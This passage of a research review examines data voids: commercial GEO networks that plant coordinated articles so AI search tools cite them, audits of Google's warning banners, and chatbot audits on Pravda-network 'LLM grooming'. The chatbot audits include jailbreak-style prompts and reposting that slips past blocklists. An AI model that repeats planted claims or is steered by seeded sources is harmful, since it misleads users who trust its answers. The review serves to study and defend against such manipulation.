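Gizmodo found that Google's record of search interest in Germain's subject was a flat line, and no reliable page or fact-check could have existed because he had just made up the contest. He didn't try the same thing with a well-covered subject, so we can't tell from his test how much the obscurity helped him. Researchers have since run more controlled tests of the five types of void.

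Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider reporter, published an article that named herself the new champion, but the AI tool she asked still named Germain. Germain suspects that his BBC article and a few blog posts had strengthened his claim by repeating it, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, the void had already begun to fill, and her false page had to compete with his. But a single failed attempt could have other explanations.

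When Gizmodo tried the hot dog question after the story came out, Google's answer was that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive eating. The correction may have been narrow, because when Scientific American's interviewer asked Google which traffic police were best at hula-hooping, the topic of another page Germain had made up, the answer named his fictional officers. Germain had also found more serious cases, such as AI answers that repeated a cannabis company's false claim that its gummies had no side effects.

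### A commercial publishing network

Some companies sell this kind of influence as generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing and placing pages so that AI search tools will use them. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one such operation across three Chinese publishing platforms. They paid a GEO company for two articles about a fictitious business, then searched for other brands promoted by the accounts that posted them, which led to more accounts. They counted an account as part of the network if it showed signs of coordination, such as using the same titles as other accounts or posting about the same brand at almost the same time.

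The study covered 1,985 accounts, which had published 466,357 apparent promotions. Only the two articles the researchers ordered are certain to have been paid for; payment for the rest is inferred. When a person checked 72 accounts by hand, 60 of the 65 that the method had assigned to the network seemed to belong there. But the sample included only seven ordinary accounts, and the method had wrongly assigned five of them to the network.

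These accounts have very few followers (the median on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, was nine), so their articles have to reach people through search engines and chatbots. Tang and colleagues asked nine AI search tools nine shopping questions, such as which brand of liver pills is good. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 percent of the 1,580 pages that the tools cited and the researchers could retrieve. The share rises to 20 percent if it includes every page that mentions the brand, some of which are genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, had the highest share by either measure. Over a quarter of its citations were to Baijiahao, Baidu's platform for user-published articles. The ChatGPT figures came from models released in 2024 and may not apply to the current product.

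One campaign promoted a bicycle brand as the "king" in a supposedly traditional ranking of one king and four queens. Over about two years, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles that named the brand. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road bikes, it repeated this ranking in two of three attempts and cited pages that contained it. Google's AI summary named an established rival as king and attributed the promoted brand's title to commercial promotion.

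Wenxin's answer would pass a common test of AI search, in which a reviewer checks whether the cited pages support the answer. Tang and colleagues point out that this test can't show whether someone planted the pages. An answer about Ulvexa could likewise pass by quoting the promoters' claims accurately. A reviewer would also have to find out who wrote the sources and whether they were independent of one another.

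The study doesn't show that the network's articles caused the recommendations. In a larger set of answers to 14 other questions, the tools named the network's clients 52 percent of the time and leading brands 68 percent of the time. But clients that published more articles weren't named more often, and some also had genuine press coverage.

Obscurity also probably doesn't explain the network's reach. Tang and colleagues didn't measure how often people ask their test questions, but many concern everyday purchases. The tools named the network's clients in at least 79 percent of answers in some categories, such as exam preparation and home storage devices, but in at most 17 percent in others, such as cat food and air conditioners. None of these subjects looks obscure, and the researchers couldn't tell what caused the difference. Where an official record existed, the tools often found it. When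 asked whether one stock-advice firm was reliable, they mentioned its regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers, although the network had published articles defending the firm.

Filters that target a particular style of article may not work for long. In March 2026, Chinese national television exposed a GEO service, using ranked lists as its main example. Ranking titles fell from 50 percent of the network's promotions on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18 percent the following September, while titles phrased as buyers' questions became more common. The accounts still posted in coordinated bursts and copied one another's titles. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend that AI search tools evaluate the account behind an article as well as the website, and stop treating pages from one coordinated group as independent evidence.

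## Audits of search engines with large sets of queries

An audit can, at least in principle, show how often searches go wrong, which individual cases can't. Researchers pick the queries first, run all of them and count the bad results, so the count depends on which queries they pick. Outsiders can't sample from Google's own logs, and ORCAS, a public list of real Bing queries released by Microsoft, includes only queries that many people had entered.

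### A sample of search directives

Robertson and colleagues avoided this problem by taking queries from social media. They collected posts from 2006 to 2023 that linked to a page of search results. Such a link is a search directive that runs a preset query when someone clicks it. About 1.8 million accounts had posted these links, which contained 1.44 million different queries. The researchers ran the queries on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, always from the same location, and saved the first page of results.

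Because the researchers didn't choose the subjects, the sample includes some that few people designing an audit would think of, such as cricket tournaments, cryptocurrency scams, and parasitic lizards that supposedly control celebrities' brains. Only 0.11 percent of the queries contained a term from the researchers' lists of known conspiracy theories, while 11 percent contained a political term.

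The sample still differs from ordinary searches. Its queries average 4.5 words, whereas by one estimate 82 percent of US searches have three words or fewer. Someone also chose to share each search, perhaps because of its results, which could make bad results more common than usual. But many of the queries were years old when the researchers ran them, so reliable pages may have filled voids that existed when the searches were shared. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

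### Google's warning banners

Google used three kinds of banner. The low-relevance banner told searchers there weren't many great matches for their search. The low-quality banner, announced in 2022, said there weren't many great results and that some might not have reliable information on the topic. The third said results were changing quickly.

| | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
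| Low-relevance banners | 14,121 | 13,406 | 18,593 |
| Low-quality banners | 301 | 221 | 0 |
| Rapidly-changing banners | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Pages with an average site score of 0.5 or less | 0.83% | 0.72% | 0.63% |
| Pages flagged by the researchers' model | 1.16% | 0.44% | 0.72% |

About 1 percent of the queries produced a banner of some kind, but warnings about low-quality results appeared on only 0.021 percent in the first wave and 0.015 percent in the second. In the first wave, Google warned that it had found few good matches 47 times as often as it warned that the results were unreliable. A relevance warning is easier to justify because it only requires a judgment about how well the pages fit the query.

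Low-quality banners were more common when the sites in the results had low scores and when the query contained a conspiracy keyword. They were also more common when Google reported fewer matching pages and when the sites had less traffic. The last two patterns are some evidence of a link with obscurity, but the four factors together explained only a small part of where the banners appeared.

Queries containing conspiracy keywords didn't generally lead to low-scoring sites. Their results had an average site score of 0.80, slightly above the 0.78 for queries with neither conspiracy nor political terms. This fits the idea that search engines handle well-known falsehoods best.

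Of the 301 banners in the first wave, 141 appeared for queries that seemed designed to lead people to a network of websites about the "Children's Immortality Project", which argues that children die only because adults teach them about death. The project's creator believed Google was censoring him, and the researchers found hundreds of keyword-filled sites promoting his message. Any pattern in the low-quality banners therefore partly reflects how Google treated this network.

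People could easily avoid the low-quality banner by adding "site:" and a web address to a query, which limits the results to that site. No query with this kind of operator produced the banner. One directive sent people to "covid vaccine detox site:naturalnews.com", which returns pages only from a site with a score of 0. Google has said that it respects users' choices to look for content it considers low quality. That makes sense for people who type the operator themselves, but someone who clicks a link may not notice that another person has narrowed the search.

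The banners also appeared and disappeared within hours. In June 2024 the researchers reran the 301 queries roughly every four hours, for a total of 73 runs. On average, 3.2 percent of the queries that had a banner in one run had lost it by the next. Forty queries had a banner in every run, 166 never had one, and 90 had one in only some runs. The query "vril lizard", which refers to a supposed brain-controlling lizard, got a banner only when the researchers put quotation marks around it, and that banner was gone by the next day.

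Changes in the results explain some of this variation. For 25 of the 90 variable queries, the banner appeared exactly when one particular page was among the results. The queries that always had a banner also had the most stable results. Google's banner therefore seems to have depended more on the results than on the wording of the query, although the researchers found no rule that explained every case.

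In August 2024, Robertson and colleagues made small changes to the 301 queries to see how the banners would respond, but they found no low-quality banners then or in the September wave. They think Google may have discontinued the low-quality banner. The data don't support the idea that Google's August ranking update improved the results enough to make the banners unnecessary. Among queries that had a banner in both earlier waves, the average site score barely moved, from 0.627 in March to 0.619 in September. Low-relevance banners hadn't replaced the low-quality ones either, because the same queries produced fewer of them than in any of the June runs.

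### Bad results without a banner

To find bad results that Google hadn't marked, the researchers first averaged the domain quality scores of the sites on each page of results. They counted a page as low quality if its average was 0.5 or less. In the first wave, this test picked out about 40 times as many pages as had a low-quality banner. Google had put the banner on only 0.45 percent of the pages the test picked out.

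The true number could be much higher, because the test can't detect a bad page made up of unrated sites. The 0.83 percent in the table is a share of all 1.44 million pages, including those that couldn't be scored, which count as acceptable by default. Among the roughly 890,000 pages that could be scored, the share is 1.3 percent. Even a scored page's average may be based on only one or two sites. When the researchers went back to the queries that had once received low-quality banners, 81 to 90 percent of the sites in the results had no rating. Ratings would have been especially useful for these searches, because Google had distrusted the results.

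For their second test, Robertson and colleagues trained a model to predict Google's low-quality banners from the wording of the query and the names and page titles of the sites in the results. The model doesn't use site ratings, so it can also be applied to pages that the ratings miss. It flagged between 0.44 and 1.16 percent of pages with at least 90 percent confidence, which the researchers put at 29 to 58 times the number of banners.

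This estimate is uncertain because banners were much more common in the model's training data than in the full sample. The model was trained on 301 queries with a banner and 903 without, or one in four with a banner, compared with about one in 4,800 in the full sample. Its accuracy on held-out examples implies that it flagged roughly 2 percent of those without a banner. Some of these may have deserved one, and the 90 percent cutoff should remove many of the mistakes. But if the model wrongly flagged even 0.5 percent of the full sample, that would be about 7,000 pages, more than it flagged in total in March 2024.

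Two people checked the model's 20 most confident predictions and judged that most of them deserved a banner. But 15 of the 20 queries led to the Children's Immortality Project, so this check provides little evidence about the thousands of other pages the model flagged.

The two tests give similar totals but could be finding different pages. The model's training examples came from the pages that had Google's low-quality banner in the first wave, and only 18 percent of those pages also had a low average site score. The totals also changed differently over time. The share of low-scoring pages fell in each wave, while the share flagged by the model dropped by more than half and then rose again.

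### Are there 38.5 million data voids a day?

Robertson and colleagues used the model to estimate how often people run into data voids on Google. Its average rate over the three waves was 0.77 percent. They assumed 5 billion searches a day, extrapolating from the 3.3 billion that Google reported for 2012:

$$5{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0077 = 38{,}500{,}000$$

They then estimated that 0.3 percent of these voids, or 115,500 a day, would have had a low-quality banner.

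The second figure seems to mix two definitions of a data void. The 0.77 percent comes from the model, but 0.3 percent is close to the share of low-scoring pages that had a banner (0.45 percent in the first wave and 0.28 percent in the second). Among pages the model flagged, the share was 2.0 percent in the first wave and 2.6 percent in the second. Those rates give between 600,000 and 900,000 voids with a banner each day, depending on whether the average includes the third wave, which had no banners. Multiplying the overall banner rate by 5 billion gives the same range. The published figure is therefore too low by a factor of about five to eight.

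A bigger problem with the 38.5 million estimate is that it treats Google's daily searches as a random draw from the directive queries. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that their sample isn't representative. Their average counts each query once, however many people search for it. If half of all searches were for popular things that almost never lead to a void, and the other half resembled the sample, the estimate would fall to about 19 million. If the rarer searches led to voids more often than the sample did, it would rise above 19 million. The model's rate is also unstable, with single waves giving estimates from 22 million to 58 million.

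The researchers suggest that their rates may be a lower bound for search engines in general, partly because Google works to keep unreliable pages out. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression*, an October 2025 audit of searches about LGBTIQ+ topics and people, offers some support for this. Google's first page had an average of 0.3 results from low-credibility sites, compared with 1.9 on Yandex and 2.9 on Mojeek, a small independent search engine. But Bing had only 0.1, so Google doesn't always return the fewest.

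### Audits since the banners disappeared

Two later audits of Google examined the quality of its sources rather than its banners, and both included AI summaries. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and used the same set of site scores as Robertson and colleagues. Sites cited in the AI summaries averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for sites in the ordinary results on the same pages.

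Robertson and colleagues found an average of 0.79 in September 2024, but their audit left out Facebook and YouTube, which have low scores that are hard to interpret, and the later audit seems to have kept them. Its lower figure of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that Google's results have become worse. Including the two sites may also account for part of the AI summaries' advantage. Trending queries are also a poor guide to rare ones, because Google lists a query as trending when many people are searching for it.

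*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Google results with AI summaries for 11,500 queries in December 2025. The top result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 53 percent of queries in ordinary search, but for 40 percent in the AI summaries. The summaries therefore probably rely more on unrated sites.

In a separate test, Grossman and colleagues searched for what several hundred American politicians were known for. Sites with medium or low credibility ratings made up 11.4 percent of the sources in AI summaries and 10.6 percent of those in ordinary results. This gap is small, and Xu and colleagues found one in the opposite direction. The two audits used different ratings and different kinds of queries, and only about half of the sources in the politician test had a rating.

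Both audits found that longer queries are more likely to produce an AI summary. In Xu and colleagues' data, 10 percent of one-word queries produced one, compared with 58 percent of queries of six or more words. Longer queries also tend to be rarer, so people may see AI summaries most often on searches for which Google has few earlier clicks to learn from, though neither audit measured this directly.

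The AI summaries were also less stable than the ordinary results. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment and measured how much the two sets of sources overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary results scored 0.78 and AI summaries 0.66. An audit that runs each query once could therefore miss a bad source that another user would see.

One of their trending queries fell into a breaking-news void. On the day of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, but before the fight, the AI summary named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but the only one that said he had won was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. AI summaries appeared for 8 percent of the trending queries in this audit, and less often for those that had started trending in the previous five days. Google may be holding them back while the facts are unsettled.

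### Working backward from unreliable sites

Another way to find data voids is to start with unreliable websites and look for the searches that lead to them. Williams, Carragher and Carley (2024), in *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines*, call these searches "dredge words". They took search phrases from Ahrefs, a company that tracks Google rankings, and ran them on Google themselves. They found 73,843 phrases for which at least one of 836 unreliable sites appeared in the top ten results.

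Many dredge words aren't data voids. Some of the most common on social media were the names of the sites themselves, such as "infowars", and a search for a site's name should return that site. Others were the Sanskrit names of yoga poses, which led to Gaia, a site that also publishes pseudoscience. One unreliable site among ten results may do little harm if the rest are good. But the list also includes "flu shot injury", which a worried parent might well search for.

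Small differences in wording changed the results here too. In June 2024, when the researchers searched Google for "indigo children", supposedly children with special powers, it showed an extract from Wikipedia that called the idea pseudoscientific. When they searched for "indigo children meaning", it showed a definition describing them as "kids with indigo-colored auras". Someone who doesn't recognize the term might easily add "meaning" to the search.

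Williams and colleagues also searched 3.6 billion tweets about Covid for a smaller set of dredge words. After they removed the noisiest matches, 421,000 tweets remained, of which only 2 percent linked to the corresponding unreliable site. A reader curious about the phrase in one of the other tweets would probably turn to a search engine.

The researchers started from bad sites, so their list can't show what share of searches lead to one. It also lacks search volumes, so a phrase that thousands of people look up each day counts the same as one that hardly anyone uses. The list is more useful as a source of test queries.

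### High demand but few reliable pages

Some voids concern questions that a great many people ask. *Into the Void* (Nigatu, Abdelkadir and colleagues, 2025) studied health searches in Amharic and Tigrinya, which have roughly 57 million and 10 million speakers, mainly in Ethiopia and Eritrea. Both are low-web-data languages, which have relatively little digital text. The researchers wrote 465 queries about diseases common in the two countries and ran them on YouTube, which many people use as a search engine. They also searched TikTok for the disease names.

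The results often failed to answer the question. Searches about HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, returned videos about computer viruses. The Amharic term for anemia literally means "blood decline", and searching for it returned videos about blood pressure. A query about medication for anxiety returned a prayer video over 90 minutes long, with 1.8 million views. Searches about breast cancer returned videos promising that a fruit could kill cancer within minutes.

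The researchers checked 50 of the most-viewed videos by hand. Only two cited their sources. Many of the creators presented themselves as doctors, but the researchers could confirm this for just five, and only by following links to their accounts on other platforms. YouTube had verified none of them as health sources. Its scheme for individual health professionals covers only about ten countries, which don't include Ethiopia or Eritrea. These videos reached large audiences without this kind of review, so popularity doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked a source.

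The study didn't run the same queries in English, so it can't show how much worse the results are in Amharic or Tigrinya. One person judged each video, and the most-viewed videos may not be typical. Google's web search could also behave differently from YouTube and TikTok.

In other cases demand suddenly overtakes supply. In their Covid vaccine study, Scalco and colleagues compared interest in a subject with the amount published about it and found voids lasting up to 29 days. During voids, sites that NewsGuard scored at least 75 out of 100 made up 80 percent of rated links on Facebook, down from 85 percent at normal times, and 64 percent on Twitter, down from 69 percent. The least reliable sites' share rose by about five percentage points on Twitter but less than one on Facebook.

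These are proportions of what people posted, which may differ from what a search engine would have returned. When the researchers added artificial spikes to made-up data, the method made no false detections among the largest spikes, but its scores imply that it found only about half of them.

### The missing search counts

None of these audits grouped queries by how often people search for them and compared the results. Only Scalco and colleagues measured demand as part of their test, and they used it to find surges of interest. Robertson and colleagues came closest to such a comparison by checking which of their directive queries also appeared in ORCAS. They found 154,833, including "lizard people conspiracy" and "facebook illuminati". The model classified 1,972 of these as deserving a low-quality banner.

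That is 1.3 percent, slightly more than the 1.16 percent the model flagged in the whole first wave. If rare queries were much worse, common queries should have had a clearly lower rate. But this is a weak test, because Microsoft had removed potentially offensive queries from ORCAS, and the list dates from around January 2020, so a query missing from it could have become popular later. It's also unclear whether the researchers used the same 90 percent cutoff for this count. And if many of the model's flags are mistakes, those mistakes could be spread evenly over common and rare queries and hide a real difference.

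These audits found many searches that returned poor results without a warning, but they can't show whether rarity made the results worse or how many people saw those results. "Lizard people conspiracy" and "vril lizards droning process" each count as one query in the sample. ORCAS shows that many people had searched for the first, but the second may have had hardly any searchers beyond those who clicked the link.

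## Audits of chatbots with known false claims

Most chatbot audits ask about claims that fact-checkers have already shown to be false and check whether the chatbot repeats them. Many of these audits test Russian propaganda. In the first half of 2025, NewsGuard and a group of academics tested some of the same claims. NewsGuard blamed the false answers on a deliberate campaign to influence chatbots, while the academics blamed data voids.

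### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated its output at 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, and one of the English-language ones averaged only 955 visitors a month. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard concluded that the network's operators were flooding the web with false claims so that chatbots would absorb and repeat them. Researchers call this tactic large language model (LLM) grooming.

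NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumed it was true, and a "malign" prompt was designed to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 34 percent repeated the false claim, 48 percent debunked it and 18 percent did neither. When asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as fact. Zelensky had not banned the app, which had never been available in Ukraine.

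Most of the false answers didn't link to the Pravda network. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 of the 450 linked to false stories on the network's sites, and some of those debunked the claim. At least 95 false answers had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which would account for about 30 of the 95 if those two were as error-prone as the rest. The rest of the answers may have drawn on other sites that carried the same stories.

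*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters. The paper also argued that NewsGuard had grouped answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it. NewsGuard's scoring rules do have a separate category for debunks, but they count an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution.

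In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues ran their own audit, asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three covered broad claims that major news outlets had debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five closely matched Pravda stories about details too minor for anyone to have debunked publicly, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers asked each chatbot every question eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern, and collected 416 answers.

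Only 21 of the answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. None of those 34 answers were to the broad questions. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite the Pravda network when they can't find anything better, and that users would rarely see such citations under normal conditions.

A later audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, instead counted how often four chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). These sources range from official government channels to covert propaganda sites. The chatbots cited them in 18 percent of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine, but only two links in the whole audit led to the Pravda network.

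| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | ISD, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Questions | 45 | 13 | 15, each in five languages |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malign | Neutral | Neutral, biased and malicious |
| Repeated a false claim | 34% | 5% | Not measured |
| Cited the Pravda network | 12% | 8% | Two links in total |

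NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues differ much more on how often chatbots repeat the network's claims than on how often they cite it. Prompt wording probably explains a good part of the difference in repetition. NewsGuard's published example asks why Zelensky banned Truth Social, whereas Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he did. NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for its neutral prompts, so a direct comparison isn't possible. Wording made a large difference in ISD's tests, where chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for "malicious" ones, which demanded sources for a fixed opinion.

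### How strong is the evidence for data voids?

The 416 answers are less informative than 416 answers to different questions would be, because asking a chatbot the same question eight times reveals little more about obscure questions in general than asking it once. An appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, shows that all 34 citations came from five questions and two chatbots. Copilot gave 28 of them and Grok gave six. On three of the questions, Copilot cited Pravda all eight times.

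Counting questions is therefore more informative than counting answers. Five of the 13 questions led to a Pravda citation, and all five were among the ten narrow ones. If we picked five of the 13 at random, the chance that all of them would be narrow is:

$$\frac{\binom{10}{5}}{\binom{13}{5}} = \frac{252}{1287} \approx 0.20$$

A result like this would turn up about one time in five even if narrowness made no difference. The researchers' regression did find a statistically significant link between the most specific questions and Pravda citations, but it's unclear how much weight the repeated answers deserve. The other five narrow questions produced no Pravda citations, so narrowness alone isn't enough to cause them.

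We also can't learn much about the false answers from the citations, because the two mostly came from different chatbots. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited Pravda. Copilot cited Pravda often but usually expressed some doubt. Overall, only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim. Of the other 30, ten described "conflicting reports", which gives a propaganda site more credit than it deserves. Ten called the claim unverified, nine connected it with disinformation outlets or campaigns, and one identified Pravda itself as a source of disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that the models made up some of the false answers.

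Flooding and data voids are also compatible explanations. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming worked, chatbots would cite Pravda in answers to all kinds of questions. But a flood of articles could easily affect answers only on neglected subjects. The network adds to $B$, the number of unreliable pages, on every subject it covers, but the ratio $B/G$ becomes large only where $G$, the number of reliable pages, is small. Pravda citations would then be concentrated in narrow questions, as the researchers found.

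They have a better argument about the operators' intentions. The network mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and a campaign aimed at data voids would presumably be more selective. NewsGuard's evidence of intent includes a Moscow talk in which John Mark Dougan, an American-born propagandist, said that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. A site that republishes everything will fill some data voids even if its operators don't intend it to.

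In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), NewsGuard's own editor for AI and foreign influence, accepts much of the data-void explanation. Sadeghi writes that chatbots do well on events the mainstream press has covered heavily. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, every chatbot except the Chinese model DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. The chatbots did worse with Jepp Hansen, a nonexistent Danish fighter pilot who, Russian state media claimed, had died in a missile strike while training Ukrainians. Several repeated the story as fact. Before the story appeared, searches for the name had led only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America.

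Hansen is much like the imaginary supplement Ulvexa, since the people who made up his story also supplied nearly all the information available about him. But Bucha and Hansen are two hand-picked examples, and Sadeghi doesn't give failure rates for heavily and lightly covered events. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells debunks of false claims to AI companies.

Language may also create voids. Sadeghi describes tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, which have fewer reliable sources to compete with it. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between languages in ISD's tests, with Russian state-attributed sources in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and 9 of 60 each in French and German. These findings are compatible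 because ISD tested only languages with extensive news coverage.

ISD found that chatbots cited Russian sources in almost a quarter of answers about Ukraine's military recruitment, and least often in answers about refugees. Maristany de las Casas suggests that data voids might explain this difference, but ISD didn't measure how many reliable pages existed on each subject, and recruitment was not an obscure topic. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, offers an explanation that doesn't require a data void. State-aligned outlets publish a great deal, reach readers worldwide and are easy to access, and AI developers rely on such sources for training.

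### Blocking known sites

Chatbots cited the Pravda network even though a French government agency had exposed it in February 2024 and NewsGuard gave it 7.5 points out of 100. A chatbot that used these ratings could have dropped the sites already on the list, although the network keeps adding new ones.

Some companies seem to have blocked the network, with limited success. When NewsGuard repeated its test in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian disinformation, citing other propaganda outlets instead. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's websites in March 2025 and began using the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. The March date is doubtful, because Alyukov and colleagues recorded Copilot citing Pravda websites 28 times on April 22.

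Reposting gets around a blocklist in much the same way. In ISD's audit, ChatGPT's answers to Italian, Spanish and German prompts cited an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had republished, and listed it next to verified sources. The EU has sanctioned RT, so the broadcaster's own site is an obvious candidate for blocking, but few raters are likely to have looked at a small Azerbaijani site with little reach in western Europe.

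### Fewer refusals and more false answers

NewsGuard has regularly audited ten leading chatbots since July 2024. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), it reported that the chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The share of prompts they didn't answer fell from 31 percent to zero over the same year. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search. Chatbots that used to say their information was out of date could now search for an answer, and they sometimes found false information.

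In August 2026, Lin and Blachez reported in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* that ten Western chatbots failed 24 percent of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 35 percent, because it covers only pro-China claims and counts refusals as failures. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53 percent of the time, mainly because they often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

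The table applies the same rule to all three years. The share of debunks for 2024 and 2025 is what remains after subtracting false answers and refusals.

| | Repeated the claim | Didn't answer | Debunked it | Failed to debunk it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 49% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| August 2026, Western chatbots | At most 24% | At most 24% | 76% | 24% |

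Correct answers rose from 51 to 65 percent in the same year that false answers nearly doubled. Whether chatbots got better or worse that year depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with no answer. People who get no answer can look elsewhere, which they may not do after getting a false one.

The chatbots seem to have been declining the questions they were most likely to get wrong. As refusals disappeared, false answers rose by 17 percentage points and debunks by 14. If performance on the other prompts stayed the same, about 55 percent of the new answers were false, compared with 26 percent (18 out of 69) of the answers they were already giving in 2024.

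The choice of claims can also change these rates by as much as a year of development does. NewsGuard's July 2024 audit used claims from a single Russian operation, and chatbots repeated them 32 percent of the time. In the next month's audit, the rate was 18 percent. The difference between any two audits means little unless they used equally difficult claims.

### A test with recent claims

The best evidence that chatbots can cope with new falsehoods comes from a test that the US broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* covers 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.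 NPR ran them on four search engines and also collected the AI summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo.

The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it began by correcting the claim, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When NewsGuard asked the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, all six rejected the premise. The story was weeks old, so they had probably relied on what they found online rather than their training.

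Some chatbots also assessed where a claim came from. When asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said the reported figures seemed to originate with Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Checking whether sources are independent in this way could work even for an unfamiliar subject.

As a group, the AI summaries debunked most of the stories, but less often than the chatbots did. Google's usually succeeded, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its failure rate is based on fewer than 15 answers.

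NPR also found that chatbots left false stories completely unchallenged less often than pages of ordinary links did, while AI summaries did so more often. The comparison favors the links, because a page of results passed if even one relevant link didn't uncritically repeat the story. A page with one good article and five bad ones would pass, while a summary based on the bad ones would fail. This may explain some of the AI summaries' disadvantage, and it makes the chatbots' result more impressive.

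Some answers were only partly wrong. In one case, a fake video imitating the French magazine Le Point claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Many readers would have stopped before reaching this accurate caveat.

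NPR's results for Claude suggest that bad sources still contributed to some of its failures. State-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded. They may have misled the model, or they may have been more common in the search results when there was little else to find.

Google objected that the test queries were rare, but all 15 stories had spread on both websites and social media, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked each one. The test therefore shows that chatbots can often handle a falsehood within weeks or months of it appearing, but not how they handle one that nobody has investigated.

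### Claims that someone has already checked

An auditor has to know whether a claim is false to score a chatbot's answer about it. The easiest way is to take claims from a fact-checker's files, as NewsGuard does for its audits. But a test built this way contains only claims that someone has already checked. If a published fact-check makes a claim easier for chatbots to reject, the test will overstate how well they handle unchecked claims. This matters a great deal for rare queries, because one of the three meanings of obscurity is that no rater or fact-checker has looked.

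NPR reports two findings from researchers including Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion in Zurich. AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse, as the data-void theory predicts. They also do much better on a false claim if fact-checks of it were in their training data.

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, a preprint that matches NPR's account of the second finding, covers 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications from eight known influence operations, an average of nine answers for each model and fabrication. The models correctly rejected a fabrication 93 percent of the time if at least one certified fact-checking organization had debunked it, and 76 percent if none had.

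An audit that used only the fact-checked claims would have reported the 93 percent. Suppose fact-checkers have covered a share $q$ of all the false claims that people ask about, and that the two rates hold generally. The models' overall success rate would then be:

$$0.93q + 0.76(1-q)$$

If $q$ were 10 percent, the models would reject about 78 percent of false claims, 15 percentage points fewer than the audit suggested.

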